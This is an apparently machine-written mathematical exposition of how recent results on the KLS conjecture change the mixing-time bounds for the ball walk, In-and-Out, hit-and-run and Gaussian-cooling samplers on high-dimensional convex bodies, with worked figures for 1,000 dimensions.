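The 1995 theorem gives a similar bound with the trace of the covariance matrix (the sum of the variances along the axes) in place of ‖Cov(μ)‖ψ_n². The improvement from the KLS theorem therefore depends on how many directions are wide. For an isotropic body, the trace is n and the norm is 1, so the theorem can reduce the bound by a factor of order n. For the isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions stretched by a factor of 100 along one axis, the trace is 10,999 and the norm is 10,000. The theorem reduces this bound by at most about 10%, and its constant may cancel that gain. Rounding such a body first gives a much larger improvement.

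### The bound in a thousand dimensions

The table below gives the order of the mixing bound for an isotropic body, omitting constant factors and the dependence on M and ε.

| Bound on ψ_n | Order of the number of steps | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/2) (1995) | n³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| n^(1/4) (2016) | n^2.5 | 32,000,000 |
| (log n)^(1/2) (2023) | n² log n | 6,900,000 |
| (log n)^(1/4) (July 2026) | n² (log n)^(1/2) | 2,600,000 |
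| 1 (October 2026) | n² | 1,000,000 |

*Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* states a bound of n^2.5 for the ball walk, which would fall to n² if the conjecture were true. For n = 1,000, the bound fell from a billion steps to a million between 1995 and October 2026. The 2023 result had already achieved 99.4% of this reduction, and Letwin's July result brought it to 99.8%. The final proof did not change the bound in Õ notation, which leaves out powers of logarithms, because the bound had been Õ(n²) since Klartag and Lehec's polylogarithmic bound of 2022.

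The entries are useful only for comparing orders of growth, because the constants left out of the table are not small. With ψ_n ≤ 8.9, δ = 1/√n, a 2-warm start and ε = 0.01, the derivation above gives a bound of about 4.5 × 10¹¹ steps at n = 1,000, even ignoring the corners. A more careful proof would have better constants.

### Why a cube still takes n² steps

A better bound on ψ_n could not have brought the bound on the ball walk's mixing time below n². Lee and Vempala note that n² is the best possible bound for an isotropic body, because the isotropic cube attains it. The cube's Cheeger constant is 0.58 in every dimension, so bottlenecks don't cause the slow mixing there.

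Suppose the walker starts at a uniformly random point in the half of the cube where the first coordinate is positive, which is a 2-warm start. For the walker's distribution to become uniform over the whole cube, its first coordinate has to change by an amount of order 1. A step of length 1/√n in a random direction changes any given coordinate by only about 1/n. These changes have random signs, so after t steps they add up to about √t/n, and the walk needs about n² steps. In 1,000 dimensions, each step changes the first coordinate by about 0.001, and a total change of 1 takes about a million steps.

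Longer steps speed up the walk only up to a point, because the walker rejects more of them. The mean squared change in the first coordinate is about δ²/n times the probability that the proposal succeeds, so in the cube it is about (δ²/n) · e^(−0.23·δ√n). This is largest when δ is about 8.7/√n, where the walker rejects about six proposals in seven. The maximum is about 13 times the value at δ = 1/√n in any dimension, so the number of steps is still of order n².

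The cube also shows that the conductance method's upper bound is nearly tight here. In general, Lee and Vempala place the mixing time between 1/φ and (1/φ²) · log M, up to constants. The cube's conductance is of order 1/n, so this range runs roughly from n to n², and the true value is at the upper end. The walk is slow because it keeps reversing direction, not because it has to get through a narrow passage.

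### Corners and the cost of a poor start

Only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of a small ball centered at a vertex of the cube lies inside the cube. A walker that starts there waits 2ⁿ steps on average before it first moves, or about 10³⁰¹ steps in 1,000 dimensions. A warm start avoids this extreme case because it cannot concentrate on a single point. But an M-warm start can still put M times as much probability near the vertices as the uniform distribution does.

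The simplest way to deal with the corners is to ignore very small regions. An M-warm distribution puts at most ε/2 on any region whose uniform probability is below s = ε/(2M), and by stationarity this remains true after every step. Regions this small can therefore contribute little to the error, and it is enough to bound the conductance of larger ones. For this to work, the points where less than three quarters of the ball lies in K must together have probability below about s. The bound on successful proposals guarantees this if δ is of order s/√n. The conductance is then of order s/(nψ_n), and the number of steps is of order

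n² ψ_n² · (M/ε)² · log(M/ε).

The bound depends heavily on M and ε. For M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the factor (M/ε)² is 40,000, far larger than the factor by which the final proof reduced the bound at n = 1,000.

Kannan and colleagues avoided most of this slowdown with the speedy walk, the ball walk with rejected proposals left out. Each step moves to a uniformly random point in the part of the ball that lies in K. When δ is of order 1/√n, the walk's conductance is at least of order 1/(nψ_n), so the number of steps it needs depends only logarithmically on M and ε.

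Rejected proposals still use queries. Let ℓ(x) be the fraction of the ball around x that lies in K. A walker at x needs 1/ℓ(x) proposals on average to make one move. The stationary distribution of the speedy walk has density proportional to ℓ, so it gives proportionally less weight to points with long waits, and the average of 1/ℓ under this distribution is one over the average of ℓ on K. For δ = 1/√n, that is at most 2. But an M-warm start can concentrate on the points where 1/ℓ is large, which raises the average to as much as 2M. The total number of queries is then of order M n² ψ_n², up to logarithms.

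The speedy walk favours points away from the boundary, so its output also needs a correction. The algorithm multiplies the final point by 2n/(2n − 1), which is 1.0005 in 1,000 dimensions. If the resulting point lies in K, the algorithm returns it; otherwise it runs the walk again. With slightly shorter steps, this gives a nearly uniform point after at most two runs on average. Kook and colleagues point out that many papers call this combined procedure the ball walk, although its guarantee does not apply to the plain version.

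A better proof could not remove the factor M for the ball walk, because a linear dependence on M is unavoidable, according to Kook and Vempala's 2026 paper. If M is bounded by a constant, it changes the bound by at most a constant factor. If M grows exponentially with n, as it does when the walk starts in a small corner cube, the guarantee is useless even with the best possible ψ_n.

### Stepping out of the body and back in

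In-and-Out, the walk that Kook and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows the walker to leave K in the middle of a step. It has a variance h in place of the step radius, and each iteration has two parts:

1. Draw a point y from the Gaussian centred at x with variance h in every direction, whether or not y lies in K.
2. Draw points from the Gaussian centred at y with the same variance until one of them lies in K, and move there.

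If x is uniform on K and y is Gaussian around x, then the conditional distribution of x given y is a Gaussian around y restricted to K. Each half of an In-and-Out iteration replaces one of the two points with a fresh draw from its conditional distribution given the other, so the uniform distribution is stationary. In-and-Out therefore does not need to correct for the bias towards the interior that the ball walk has when its rejected steps are removed.

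The convergence proof uses C_P directly, without cuts or conductance. Let ν be the walker's current distribution. The outward step adds Gaussian noise to ν, and we can imagine adding the same noise to μ. Add it gradually, and let ν_t and μ_t be the two distributions when the noise has variance t. Their χ²-divergence falls at the rate

∫ |∇(dν_t/dμ_t)|² dμ_t ≥ χ² / (C_P + t).

The inequality is the Poincaré inequality for μ_t, applied to the density ratio. Adding noise of variance t increases the Poincaré constant by at most t, hence the denominator. Integrating from t = 0 to t = h shows that the outward step divides the divergence by at least 1 + h/C_P. The return step applies the same random rule to both distributions, so it cannot make them easier to tell apart. After k iterations,

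χ²(ν_k) ≤ χ²(ν₀) / (1 + h/C_P)ᵏ.

This argument does not require K to be convex. *The Geometry of Efficient Nonconvex Sampling* (2026) uses a similar guarantee for nonconvex sets that satisfy a Poincaré inequality, although the KLS theorem does not bound C_P for these sets.

Convexity affects how many draws the walker needs to return to K. If a draw from the Gaussian around y lands in K with probability ℓ(y), the walker needs 1/ℓ(y) draws on average. When x is uniform, the density of y is ℓ(y)/vol(K), so the average number of draws is the integral of 1/vol(K) over all of space, which is infinite. Almost all of this comes from rare points y far from K. The algorithm therefore stops and reports failure if a fixed number of draws all miss K, and the user starts it again.

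If K is convex and contains a unit ball, the points y within distance r/n of K have total volume at most (1 + r/n)ⁿ ≤ eʳ times that of K, so they contribute at most eʳ draws to the average. Kook and colleagues show that if h is slightly smaller than 1/n², y almost always falls within this distance for some r of order log log n. A Gaussian step is then about √(nh) long, slightly less than 1/√n, which is similar to a step of the ball walk. The number of iterations is of order n²C_P, up to logarithms, and the average number of queries per iteration is at most M times a power of a logarithm.

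The contraction formula has no hidden constant, so Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's bound C_P ≤ 25 gives an explicit iteration count. For an isotropic body in 1,000 dimensions, a 2-warm start (χ²-divergence at most 1) and a 1% allowed chance of failure, the published choice of h is about 1/(17n²). About two billion iterations are then enough to bring the divergence down to 0.01. For the isotropic cube, where C_P is 1.22, about 90 million are enough. The proven bound on queries is several million per iteration in this example, because it contains the fourth power of a logarithm that is about 29.

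Kook and colleagues bounded C_P with Klartag's 2023 theorem, so their iteration count included a factor of log n. The October proof removes that factor. Other logarithmic factors remain because h must be small enough for the return step to succeed, and these do not depend on ψ_n.

### A stronger guarantee on the output

The classical results for the ball walk bound the total variation distance, while In-and-Out comes with a bound on the Rényi divergence. For q > 1, the Rényi divergence of order q is

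R_q(ν‖μ) = (1/(q − 1)) · log ∫ (dν/dμ)^q dμ.

For q = 2 this is log(1 + χ²). The divergence increases with q, and as q tends to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Like the χ²-divergence, it is stricter than the total variation distance. Suppose a sampler is perfect except that with probability 0.01 it returns a point from a region whose uniform probability is one in a billion. The total variation distance is 0.01, but the region is about ten million times too likely, so the χ²-divergence is about 100,000 and R₂ is about 11.5. Kook and colleagues note that this kind of error matters in differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about one person's data.

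From an M-warm start, In-and-Out brings R_q below a chosen error in Õ(q n² ‖Cov(μ)‖) iterations, a count that also depends logarithmically on M and the error. The expected number of queries is larger by a factor of M, up to logarithmic factors, so it grows no faster with n than the ball walk's, even though the guarantee is stronger.

In-and-Out can accept a wider range of starting distributions, although the linear dependence on M remains. Kook and Vempala (2025), in *Faster Logconcave Sampling from a Cold Start in High Dimension*, show that the starting distribution need only be close to uniform in a Rényi divergence whose order is a power of a logarithm. The density ratio may then be very large if this happens only on a small enough region.

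The strongest version of the guarantee bounds the largest ratio of the output's density to the target's. Kook and Zhang (2024) prove it for the same walk in *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d³ membership queries*, but their rate depends on the log-Sobolev constant, which comes from a stronger inequality than the Poincaré constant does. Even for an isotropic log-concave distribution, the log-Sobolev constant can be as large as the diameter of the support, up to a constant factor. The KLS theorem does not bound it, so the October proof leaves the rate for this guarantee unchanged.

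## Does the proof improve the bound for hit-and-run?

The proof improves the bound by a logarithmic factor, thanks to two papers from August 2026. Before those papers, the only bound on hit-and-run that contained the KLS constant also contained the eleventh power of M/ε.

Hit-and-run picks a uniformly random line through the current point x and moves to a uniformly random point on the chord, the part of the line inside K. Arnon Boneh and A. Golan proposed it in 1979, and Robert Smith independently proposed it in 1984. The walk has no step radius to choose and never rejects a move, but it must find both ends of the chord. Bisection does this with a logarithmic number of membership queries. For example, narrowing an interval from length 100 to length 0.000001 takes 27 queries per end.

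The density of a step from x to y is proportional to 1/(ℓ(x,y) · |x − y|ⁿ⁻¹), where ℓ(x,y) is the length of the chord through both points. The density is symmetric in x and y, so the uniform distribution is stationary.

Coordinate hit-and-run uses only lines parallel to the axes. At each step, it picks one of the n coordinates at random and redraws it uniformly from the values that keep the point in K. This needs little memory and is a form of Gibbs sampling, which Valentin Turchin introduced in 1971. In a cube, the point is exactly uniform once the walk has redrawn every coordinate, which takes about 7,500 steps on average in 1,000 dimensions. But the walk's speed depends on the choice of axes. In a 100-by-1 rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, it only has to redraw both coordinates. If the rectangle is turned 45 degrees, no axis-parallel chord is longer than 1.42, and the walk needs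 on the order of 10,000 steps to get from one end to the other.

### How far a chord reaches

In the isotropic cube, the chord through a random point in a random direction averages about 8.7/√n in length, or 0.27 in 1,000 dimensions. A step typically changes the first coordinate by about 4.3/n. The mean squared change is about 24 times that of the ball walk with radius 1/√n, and nearly twice that of the ball walk with the best radius for the cube. So hit-and-run still needs on the order of n² steps, but the user doesn't have to find a good radius.

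In the isotropic ball, whose radius is about √n, the average chord length is about 3.2 in any high dimension. Each step therefore changes each coordinate by about 1/√n, and about n steps are enough to change it by order 1. The ball walk can match this only if the user knows that a step radius of order 1 is safe. Chen and Eldan (2022) point out in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* that the two walks perform similarly on the worst isotropic bodies, but hit-and-run is faster when the largest ball inside K has a radius much greater than 1.

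### The classical bounds

Lovász (1999), in *Hit-and-run mixes fast*, considered a body that contains a ball of radius r and lies inside a ball of radius R. From a warm start, the mixing time is at most of order

n² R² / r²,

up to logarithms and the dependence on the error. Lovász also showed that this is the best possible bound in terms of n, R and r.

A long cylinder, with length 2R and a unit ball as its cross-section, shows why. A random direction has a component of about 1/√n along the axis, and the chord in that direction reaches the side after a distance of about 1/√n. Each step therefore moves the walker about 1/n along the axis, forward or backward at random, so covering a distance of R takes about (nR)² steps.

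The 1999 bound needed a warm start and grew as 1/ε², up to a logarithm. Lovász and Vempala (2005), in *Hit-and-Run from a Corner*, reduced the dependence on both M and ε to a logarithm. They proved that

10¹⁰ · (n² R² / r²) · ln(M/ε)

steps bring the total variation distance below ε. The improvement came from bounding the conductance of every region, however small, by a constant times r/(nR). (This also made hit-and-run the first walk known to mix rapidly from any single interior point.) The constant is very large. For the isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions, R²/r² is 1,000, and a 2-warm start with ε = 0.01 gives a bound of about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

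In an isotropic body, R can be of order n, but only because of extreme points. Lovász and Vempala showed that the root-mean-square distance from the centroid can replace R if the bound includes two more logarithmic factors. This distance is √n for an isotropic body, so the bound becomes n³ · ln³(M/ε). By 2022, the ball walk's bound had fallen from order n³ to n² times a power of log n, but the bound for hit-and-run with a logarithmic dependence on the starting distribution was still cubic in n.

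### Why the KLS constant did not enter

The classical proofs measure distance by a ratio of lengths on a chord. If the line through u and v meets the boundary of K at p and q, in the order p, u, v, q, the cross-ratio distance is

d_K(u,v) = |u − v| · |p − q| / (|p − u| · |v − q|).

On a chord from −1 to 1, the cross-ratio distance between 0 and 0.1 is 0.22, while the distance between 0.9 and 0.95 is 1.05, although those two points are only half as far apart. This measure suits hit-and-run, which takes shorter steps near the boundary.

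Suppose S₁ and S₂ are disjoint regions of K whose points are at least d apart in this distance. The rest of K then has volume at least

d · vol(S₁) · vol(S₂) / vol(K).

This inequality holds with constant 1 for every convex body in every dimension, and 1 is the best possible constant. It contains no quantity like ψ_n that a better theorem could reduce.

The proof loses a factor of the diameter D when it converts ordinary distance into cross-ratio distance. If K contains a unit ball, two typical points have similar next steps only when they are within about 1/n of each other. The product |p − u| · |v − q| is at most |p − q|²/4, so d_K(u,v) is at least 4|u − v|/|p − q|, which is at least 4|u − v|/D. The conductance bound is therefore of order 1/(nD), and the mixing bound is of order n²D². The proof uses D, the length of the longest chord, because the argument must work for any chord. In the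 isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions, the longest chord has length about 110, even though the standard deviation in every direction is 1.

Chen and Eldan bounded the mixing time of hit-and-run in terms of ψ_n without using the cross-ratio method, but their bound depended heavily on M and ε. Kook and Vempala later wrote, in 2025, that the KLS conjecture does not imply faster mixing for hit-and-run, even in isotropic bodies, but this is true only of the cross-ratio method. The two August papers removed the heavy dependence on M and ε from the bound with ψ_n.

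### Chen and Eldan's reduction to Gaussians

For an isotropic body and an M-warm start, Chen and Eldan proved a mixing bound of order

n² ψ_n² · (M/ε)¹¹ · log⁵(M/ε),

provided that n is at least a constant times log(M/ε). (Their ψ_n is the reciprocal.)

We can explain where n² comes from using the chord variance of a function f, which is its variance along the chord the walk picks, averaged over a uniform starting point and a random direction. If f is 1 on a region S and 0 elsewhere, its chord variance is the probability that a uniformly distributed walker is in S and leaves it at the next step. A lower bound on chord variance for such functions therefore gives a lower bound on conductance.

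Let X be uniform on K, and suppose we observe X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/t in every direction. As with In-and-Out, the conditional distribution of X given the observation is a Gaussian of the same variance centered at the observed point and restricted to K. Stochastic localization produces the same distributions at time t. Conditioning on extra information never increases the conditional variance on average, so the chord variance of f under the uniform distribution is at least its average chord variance under the restricted Gaussians.

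A rough calculation that ignores the boundary of K gives the right rate. On a full Gaussian, a linear function has chord variance equal to 1/n of its variance. The inequality behind In-and-Out's convergence shows that the average variance of f given the observation is at least Var(f)/(1 + t·C_P). Take t = n, so that the Gaussian has standard deviation 1/√n along a line, similar to the length of a typical chord in the cube. The chord variance is then about

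(1/n) · Var(f)/(1 + n·C_P),

or roughly Var(f)/(n²C_P), which corresponds to about n²C_P steps.

The boundary causes the large power of M/ε. Ruizhe Zhang identifies two sources of loss in Chen and Eldan's proof. First, they set aside a layer near the boundary and use a single step scale for the remaining points, and this scale must shrink as the regions considered get smaller. Second, they need both sides of the cut to keep substantial probability during the localization process. Together these losses put a factor of s^(11/2) into the conductance bound, where s is of order ε/M. The mixing time depends on the inverse square of the conductance, so its bound contains a factor of (M/ε)^11.

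For M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the terms in M and ε multiply the new bound by about 8.5 × 10²⁸. In the older bound of n³ · ln³(M/ε), they contribute a factor of only 149. If all other constants were equal, the new bound would be smaller only in dimensions above 10²⁶. The new bound was valuable because it showed that hit-and-run itself can achieve n², and Chen and Eldan asked whether the power of M could be reduced to a power of log M.

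### Averaging over balanced segments

Zhang answered this question with a bound of order

n² ψ_n² · log³(M/ε)

for isotropic bodies, without Chen and Eldan's condition on n. The proof uses conductance but replaces the length of the worst chord with a typical spread.

Let r(x) be the largest radius at which at least 63/64 of the ball around x lies in K. Near x, Zhang measures lengths in units of r(x). If two points are closer than a constant times 1/√n in these units, the distributions of the walk's next step from each overlap substantially, so the walk can be slow only if a thin cut separates two large regions. Zhang therefore has to show that every cut has a large boundary when each piece of the boundary is weighted by r(x).

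To do this, the proof divides K into line segments, or needles. A careless division can produce needles that never cross the cut. For example, if A is the left half of a square and the needles are vertical, each needle is entirely inside or outside A. Zhang avoids this with a theorem of Klartag's from optimal transport. Suppose A has probability p, and this probability is spread evenly over K by moving it the least total distance. The probability moves along straight segments, and A occupies exactly the fraction p of every segment, measured by the conditional distribution on it. In the square example, these needles are horizontal.

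The same theorem provides a function u on K that changes by at most the distance between any two points and changes at exactly unit speed along every needle. So if σ is the standard deviation of position along a needle, σ² is the variance of u on that needle. The average of the variances within the needles is at most the total variance, and the gradient of u has length at most 1. The Poincaré inequality therefore gives

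average of σ² ≤ Var(u) ≤ C_P.

With C_P ≤ 25, the root-mean-square value of σ is at most 5 in every dimension, however long the needles are. For the half of the isotropic cube where the first coordinate is positive, the needles run parallel to the first axis and σ = 1.

On a single needle, let m be the average of r. Zhang proves that the weighted boundary of A there is at least a constant times

(m/σ) · p/(1 + log(1/p)).

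The logarithm allows for the shrinking of r towards the ends of the needle. To average m/σ over all needles, Zhang applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice:

average of m/σ ≥ (average of m)² / √(average of m² · average of σ²).

Because r is concave on K, Berwald's inequality bounds the average of m² by twice the square of the average of m. The right-hand side is therefore at least the average of m divided by √(2C_P). The average of m equals the average of r over K, which is at least of order 1/√n, so the weighted boundary is at least of order 1/(√n · ψ_n), up to the logarithm. Multiplying by the width of the cut, which is of order 1/√n, gives a conductance of at least order 1/(nψ_n), again up to a logarithm. The mixing time contains the square of this logarithm and the usual factor of log(M/ε), which together give the third power.

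### A flow that bounds the spectral gap

Kook and Vempala, whose paper is dated 18 August 2026, avoid conductance altogether. They work with the spectral gap λ of hit-and-run, which is the largest number such that every function f has chord variance at least λ · Var(f). Each step multiplies the χ²-divergence by at most (1 − λ)². They prove that if K contains a unit ball, λ is at least of order

1/(n² C_P).

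Proving this directly would mean checking every function f. Instead, for each f with mean zero, they construct an auxiliary object, called a dual certificate, that forces f to have a large chord variance. They start from a vector field u that vanishes on the boundary of K and satisfies div u = f. We can think of u as a flow of fluid that enters where f is positive and drains away where f is negative. For each direction θ, let

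g_θ = n · θᵀ(∇u)θ.

Here θᵀ(∇u)θ is the rate at which the component of u along θ changes as we move in direction θ. That component is zero at both ends of a chord, so g_θ averages to zero along every chord in direction θ. The average of g_θ over all directions is the trace of ∇u, which is div u, or f. Let f_θ be the function that replaces f by its average on each chord in direction θ. Then

Var(f) = average over θ of ∫ f g_θ dμ = average over θ of ∫ (f − f_θ) g_θ dμ.

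The first equality holds because the g_θ average to f. The second holds because f_θ is constant on each chord and g_θ averages to zero there. The average over θ of ∫ (f − f_θ)² dμ is the chord variance of f. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the chord variance can be small only if the g_θ are large, so a flow with small derivatives implies a good spectral gap.

The Babuška–Aziz constant C_BA, known from the theory of partial differential equations, measures how small such a flow can be. It is the least number such that, for every f, some flow u satisfies ∫|∇u|² dμ ≤ C_BA · Var(f). Averaging over directions then gives λ ≥ 1/(2 + C_BA).

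To bound C_BA, Kook and Vempala use an improved Poincaré inequality,

Var(f) ≤ C′ · ∫ δ(x)² |∇f(x)|² dμ,

where δ(x) is the distance from x to the boundary. Steep changes near the boundary count for less here, so C′ can be much larger than C_P. A known result for convex sets gives C_BA ≤ 1 + 4C′. The new step is to show that C′ is at most of order n²C_P.

This step compares K with a slightly smaller copy of itself. The centre of the unit ball is placed at the origin, and K is shrunk by the factor α = 1 − 1/(2n). The copy keeps at least half the volume, and each of its points is at least 1/(2n) from the boundary of K. On the copy, replacing |∇f| with δ|∇f| in the ordinary inequality therefore increases the constant by at most a factor of 2n. The proof then compares f(x) with f(αx) by integrating the gradient along the segment from αx to x. That segment has length |x|/(2n), and |x| is at most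 of order n√C_P. Kook and Vempala do this for absolute values, where both parts give a factor of order n√C_P. Passing to squares gives n²C_P.

The factor n² in C′ is unavoidable for the isotropic cube. The first coordinate has variance 1 and a gradient of length 1, but the average of δ² is only 6/((n + 1)(n + 2)). So C′ is at least (n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which is about 167,000 in 1,000 dimensions, while C_P is 1.22.

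According to their AI disclosure, GPT 5.6 Pro, guided by Kook's prompts, produced a preliminary version of the main technique, proof and figure. The two authors then verified and streamlined the argument and wrote the full proof.

### The extra factor for coordinate directions

The same flow works for coordinate hit-and-run. In place of g_θ, the proof uses gᵢ = n · ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ for each axis i. These functions also average to zero along the relevant chords, and their average over i is again div u = f. The only difference is their size. When θ is uniformly random, the average square of θᵀ(∇u)θ is about 1/n² times a sum of squared derivatives of u. With only n possible directions, the corresponding average can be as large as 1/n times that sum. The bound on the spectral gap is therefore smaller by a factor of n, or of order

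1/(n³ C_P).

Kook and Vempala say the resulting mixing bound is much better than earlier ones, which had higher powers of n, and that researchers conjecture that it is asymptotically tight. The bound is far from tight for the isotropic cube, because redrawing all the coordinates takes only about n log n steps, but a general bound also has to cover bodies that are badly aligned with the axes.

### How the two August theorems compare

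Zhang assumes that K is isotropic, while Kook and Vempala allow any convex body that contains a unit ball. Zhang's M bounds the ratio of the starting density to the target density at every point, and ε is a total variation distance. Kook and Vempala measure both the start and the error in χ²-divergence, so the starting density may exceed any fixed multiple of the target density as long as its square has a finite average. A start at a single point satisfies neither condition.

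For uniform distributions, Kook and Vempala's theorem is stronger than Zhang's. An isotropic body contains a unit ball, an M-warm start has χ²-divergence at most M − 1, and a χ²-divergence of 4ε² guarantees a total variation distance of at most ε. Their theorem therefore implies Zhang's bound with log(M/ε) in place of log³(M/ε). For a 2-warm start and a total variation error of 0.01, the logarithmic factor is 7.8 in Kook and Vempala's bound and 149 in Zhang's. The difference is larger for worse starts. If the start is uniform on a corner cube half as wide as the full cube, then M = 2ⁿ. For such an M, with C_P and ε constant, Kook and Vempala's bound grows as n³ in an isotropic body and Zhang's as n⁵.

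Unlike Kook and Vempala's theorem, Zhang's method extends to densities on K proportional to e^(−⟨b,x⟩), which some volume algorithms use as intermediate targets. If the variance in every direction lies between 1/C₀ and C₀, the bound increases by a factor of C₀². To handle densities that change quickly along a chord, Zhang compares hit-and-run with an auxiliary walk that makes only local moves, and shows that redrawing the point on the whole chord is at least as effective.

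### Inserting the October bound

Kook and Vempala bounded C_P with Klartag's 2023 theorem, so their mixing times contained a factor of log n. The general form of the October theorem, which Bizeul and colleagues state as C_P ≤ C · ‖Cov(μ)‖, removes it. For a convex body that contains a unit ball, starting at χ²-divergence M, the mixing times are now at most of order

- n² · ‖Cov(μ)‖ · log(M/ε) for hit-and-run, and
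- n³ · ‖Cov(μ)‖ · log(M/ε) for coordinate hit-and-run.

Ruizhe Zhang's bound for isotropic bodies already relied on Letwin's July bound on ψ_n, so the proof removes only a factor of √(log n), which leaves n² · log³(M/ε).

The table gives the bounds for an isotropic body, without constant factors. The last column is for n = 1,000, a 2-warm start and a total variation error of 0.01. For Kook and Vempala, M and ε are χ²-divergences.

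| Result | As first stated, with ψ_n or C_P | After October 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovász and Vempala, 2005 | n³ · log³(M/ε) | unchanged | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Chen and Eldan, 2022 | n² ψ_n² · (M/ε)¹¹ · log⁵(M/ε) | n² · (M/ε)¹¹ · log⁵(M/ε) | 8.5 × 10³⁴ |
| Zhang, August 2026 | n² ψ_n² · log³(M/ε) | n² · log³(M/ε) | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Kook and Vempala, August 2026 | n² C_P · log(M/ε) | n² · log(M/ε) | 7.8 × 10⁶ |

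As with the ball walk, the October proof removes a factor of log n from Kook and Vempala's published bound. This factor is 6.9 in 1,000 dimensions. The earlier drop from n³ to nearly n² required both the August analysis and the partial results on the conjecture that preceded the proof. The 1995 bound allows C_P to be of order n, so with that bound alone, Kook and Vempala's theorem would again give n³ for isotropic bodies.

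No later proof can reduce the n² for isotropic bodies. In the isotropic cube, the chord variance of the first coordinate x₁ is about 9.4/n², so λ is at most about 9.4/n². A starting density of 1 + x₁/√3 times the uniform density is 2-warm and has χ²-divergence 1/3. Reducing that divergence to 0.0004, which guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.01, takes at least about 0.36 · n² steps, or 360,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

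## What if no good starting distribution is known?

Often the user knows only a small ball inside K. Sampling can start from the uniform distribution on that ball, but M is then the volume of K divided by the volume of the ball. For a unit ball inside the isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions, M is about 10¹⁴²⁵. The query bounds for the ball walk and In-and-Out are proportional to M, so they are useless for this start.

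The August bound for hit-and-run depends on M only through its logarithm, but in this example log M is 3,281. Without the constant, the bound for a total variation error of 0.01 rises from 7.8 million steps for a 2-warm start to 3.3 billion. For isotropic bodies in general, log M is of order n log n, so a bound of n² · log(M/ε) becomes n³, up to logarithmic factors.

### Warming up in stages

The usual remedy is annealing, in which the algorithm samples from a sequence of distributions, each a warm start for the next. In an early version, Lovász and Simonovits intersected K with a growing ball. If the radius grows by a factor of 2^(1/n) at each stage, the volume of the intersection at most doubles, so the uniform distribution on each intersection is 2-warm for the next. In the 1,000-dimensional cube, growing the radius from 1 until the ball reaches the corners takes about 5,800 stages.

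Cousins and Vempala (2014), in *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n^3) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*, used Gaussians restricted to K, with density proportional to exp(−|x|²/(2σ²)) on K. The origin is the centre of the known unit ball. The method, called Gaussian cooling, has three steps:

1. Set σ² = 1/n. An unrestricted Gaussian with this variance has typical length 1, so about half its draws land in the unit ball. Drawing until a point lands in K gives an exact sample after about two attempts at most.
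2. Multiply σ² by 1 + α, and run a random walk from the current point with the wider restricted Gaussian as its target. Repeat.
3. Stop when the restricted Gaussian is itself a warm start for the uniform distribution on K, and run a walk for the uniform distribution from there.

In-and-Out needs only a small change for step 2. When it returns to K, it draws from a Gaussian centred slightly closer to the origin than the outside point y. A Gaussian restricted to any convex K has C_P ≤ σ², because the Gaussian factor adds curvature, so a stage takes on the order of n²σ² queries, up to logarithms. This bound does not depend on the KLS theorem.

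Doubling σ² takes about 1/α stages, so it uses about n²σ²/α queries. The total number of queries depends on how large α can be while each stage remains a warm start for the next.

### Three schedules for widening the Gaussian

Suppose K is isotropic, so that the average of |x|² is n. Cousins and Vempala kept the ratio of successive densities bounded at every point, which requires α to be about σ²/n. Each doubling then takes n²σ² · n/σ² = n³ queries.

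In 2025, Kook and Vempala reduced the number of queries below n³. They had already shown that In-and-Out needs only a start that is close in a Rényi divergence of logarithmic order, which allows a larger α, about σ/√n. Doubling σ² then takes n^2.5 · σ queries, which is below n³ at first but reaches n³ as σ² approaches n. They avoided this increase with a new bound on the log-Sobolev constant, which limits a stage to about n^2.5 queries once σ² exceeds √n. With this limit, the doublings near σ² = √n take the most queries, n^2.75.

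Kook and Vempala proved in *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling* (September 2026) that α can be about σ²/√n. Every doubling of σ² now takes about n^2.5 queries. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 30 million queries, whether σ² doubles from 0.001 (about 30,000 stages of 1,000 queries each) or from 1 (about 30 stages of a million queries each). The cooling can stop when σ² is of order √n, which in this example takes about 15 doublings from 0.001.

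The table gives the orders of growth for nearly isotropic bodies, without constants or logarithms.

| Start | α | Queries | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, Cousins and Vempala | σ²/n | n³ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Cold, Kook and Vempala, 2025 | σ/√n | n^2.75 | 180,000,000 |
| Cold, Kook and Vempala, September 2026 | σ²/√n | n^2.5 | 32,000,000 |
| Warm | none | n² | 1,000,000 |

The cubic bound holds for any well-rounded body, meaning one that contains a unit ball and has mean squared distance from the origin of order n. The September bound is n^2.5 · √Λ for a body whose centre of gravity is at the origin and whose largest variance in any direction is Λ ≥ 1. A well-rounded body can have Λ of order n, in which case this bound is also n³. The same exponents hold for general log-concave densities if the algorithm can evaluate V at any point.

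### How far apart the stages can be

Write s = 1/(2σ²), so that each stage has density proportional to e^(−s|x|²) on K. The ratio of two such densities depends on x only through |x|². Let F(s) be the logarithm of the integral of e^(−s|x|²) over K. Its first derivative is minus the average of |X|², and its second derivative is the variance of |X|², where X is a random point from that stage. Expanding F to second order, Kook and Vempala obtain

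R_q(μ_s ‖ μ_s′) ≤ (q/2) · (s − s′)² · V,

where μ_s and μ_s′ are the distributions at s and s′ < s, and V is the largest variance of |X|² anywhere along the path. For fixed q, the two stages are close if s changes by at most about 1/√V, which corresponds to α of about σ²/√V. The cost of a doubling is therefore n²√V.

The 2025 schedule amounts to using a cruder estimate of this variance. Applying the Poincaré inequality to |x|², with C_P ≤ σ², bounds the variance by 4σ²n, which grows as the Gaussian widens. But at the end of the path, where the distribution is uniform on an isotropic body, the variance is only of order n.

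### The thin-shell theorem

For every isotropic log-concave random vector X in n dimensions, the thin-shell theorem gives

Var(|X|²) ≤ C · n

with a universal constant C. It follows in one line from a bound on the Poincaré constant. The function f(x) = |x|² has gradient 2x, and the average of |X|² is n, so

Var(|X|²) ≤ C_P · E|2X|² = 4n · C_P.

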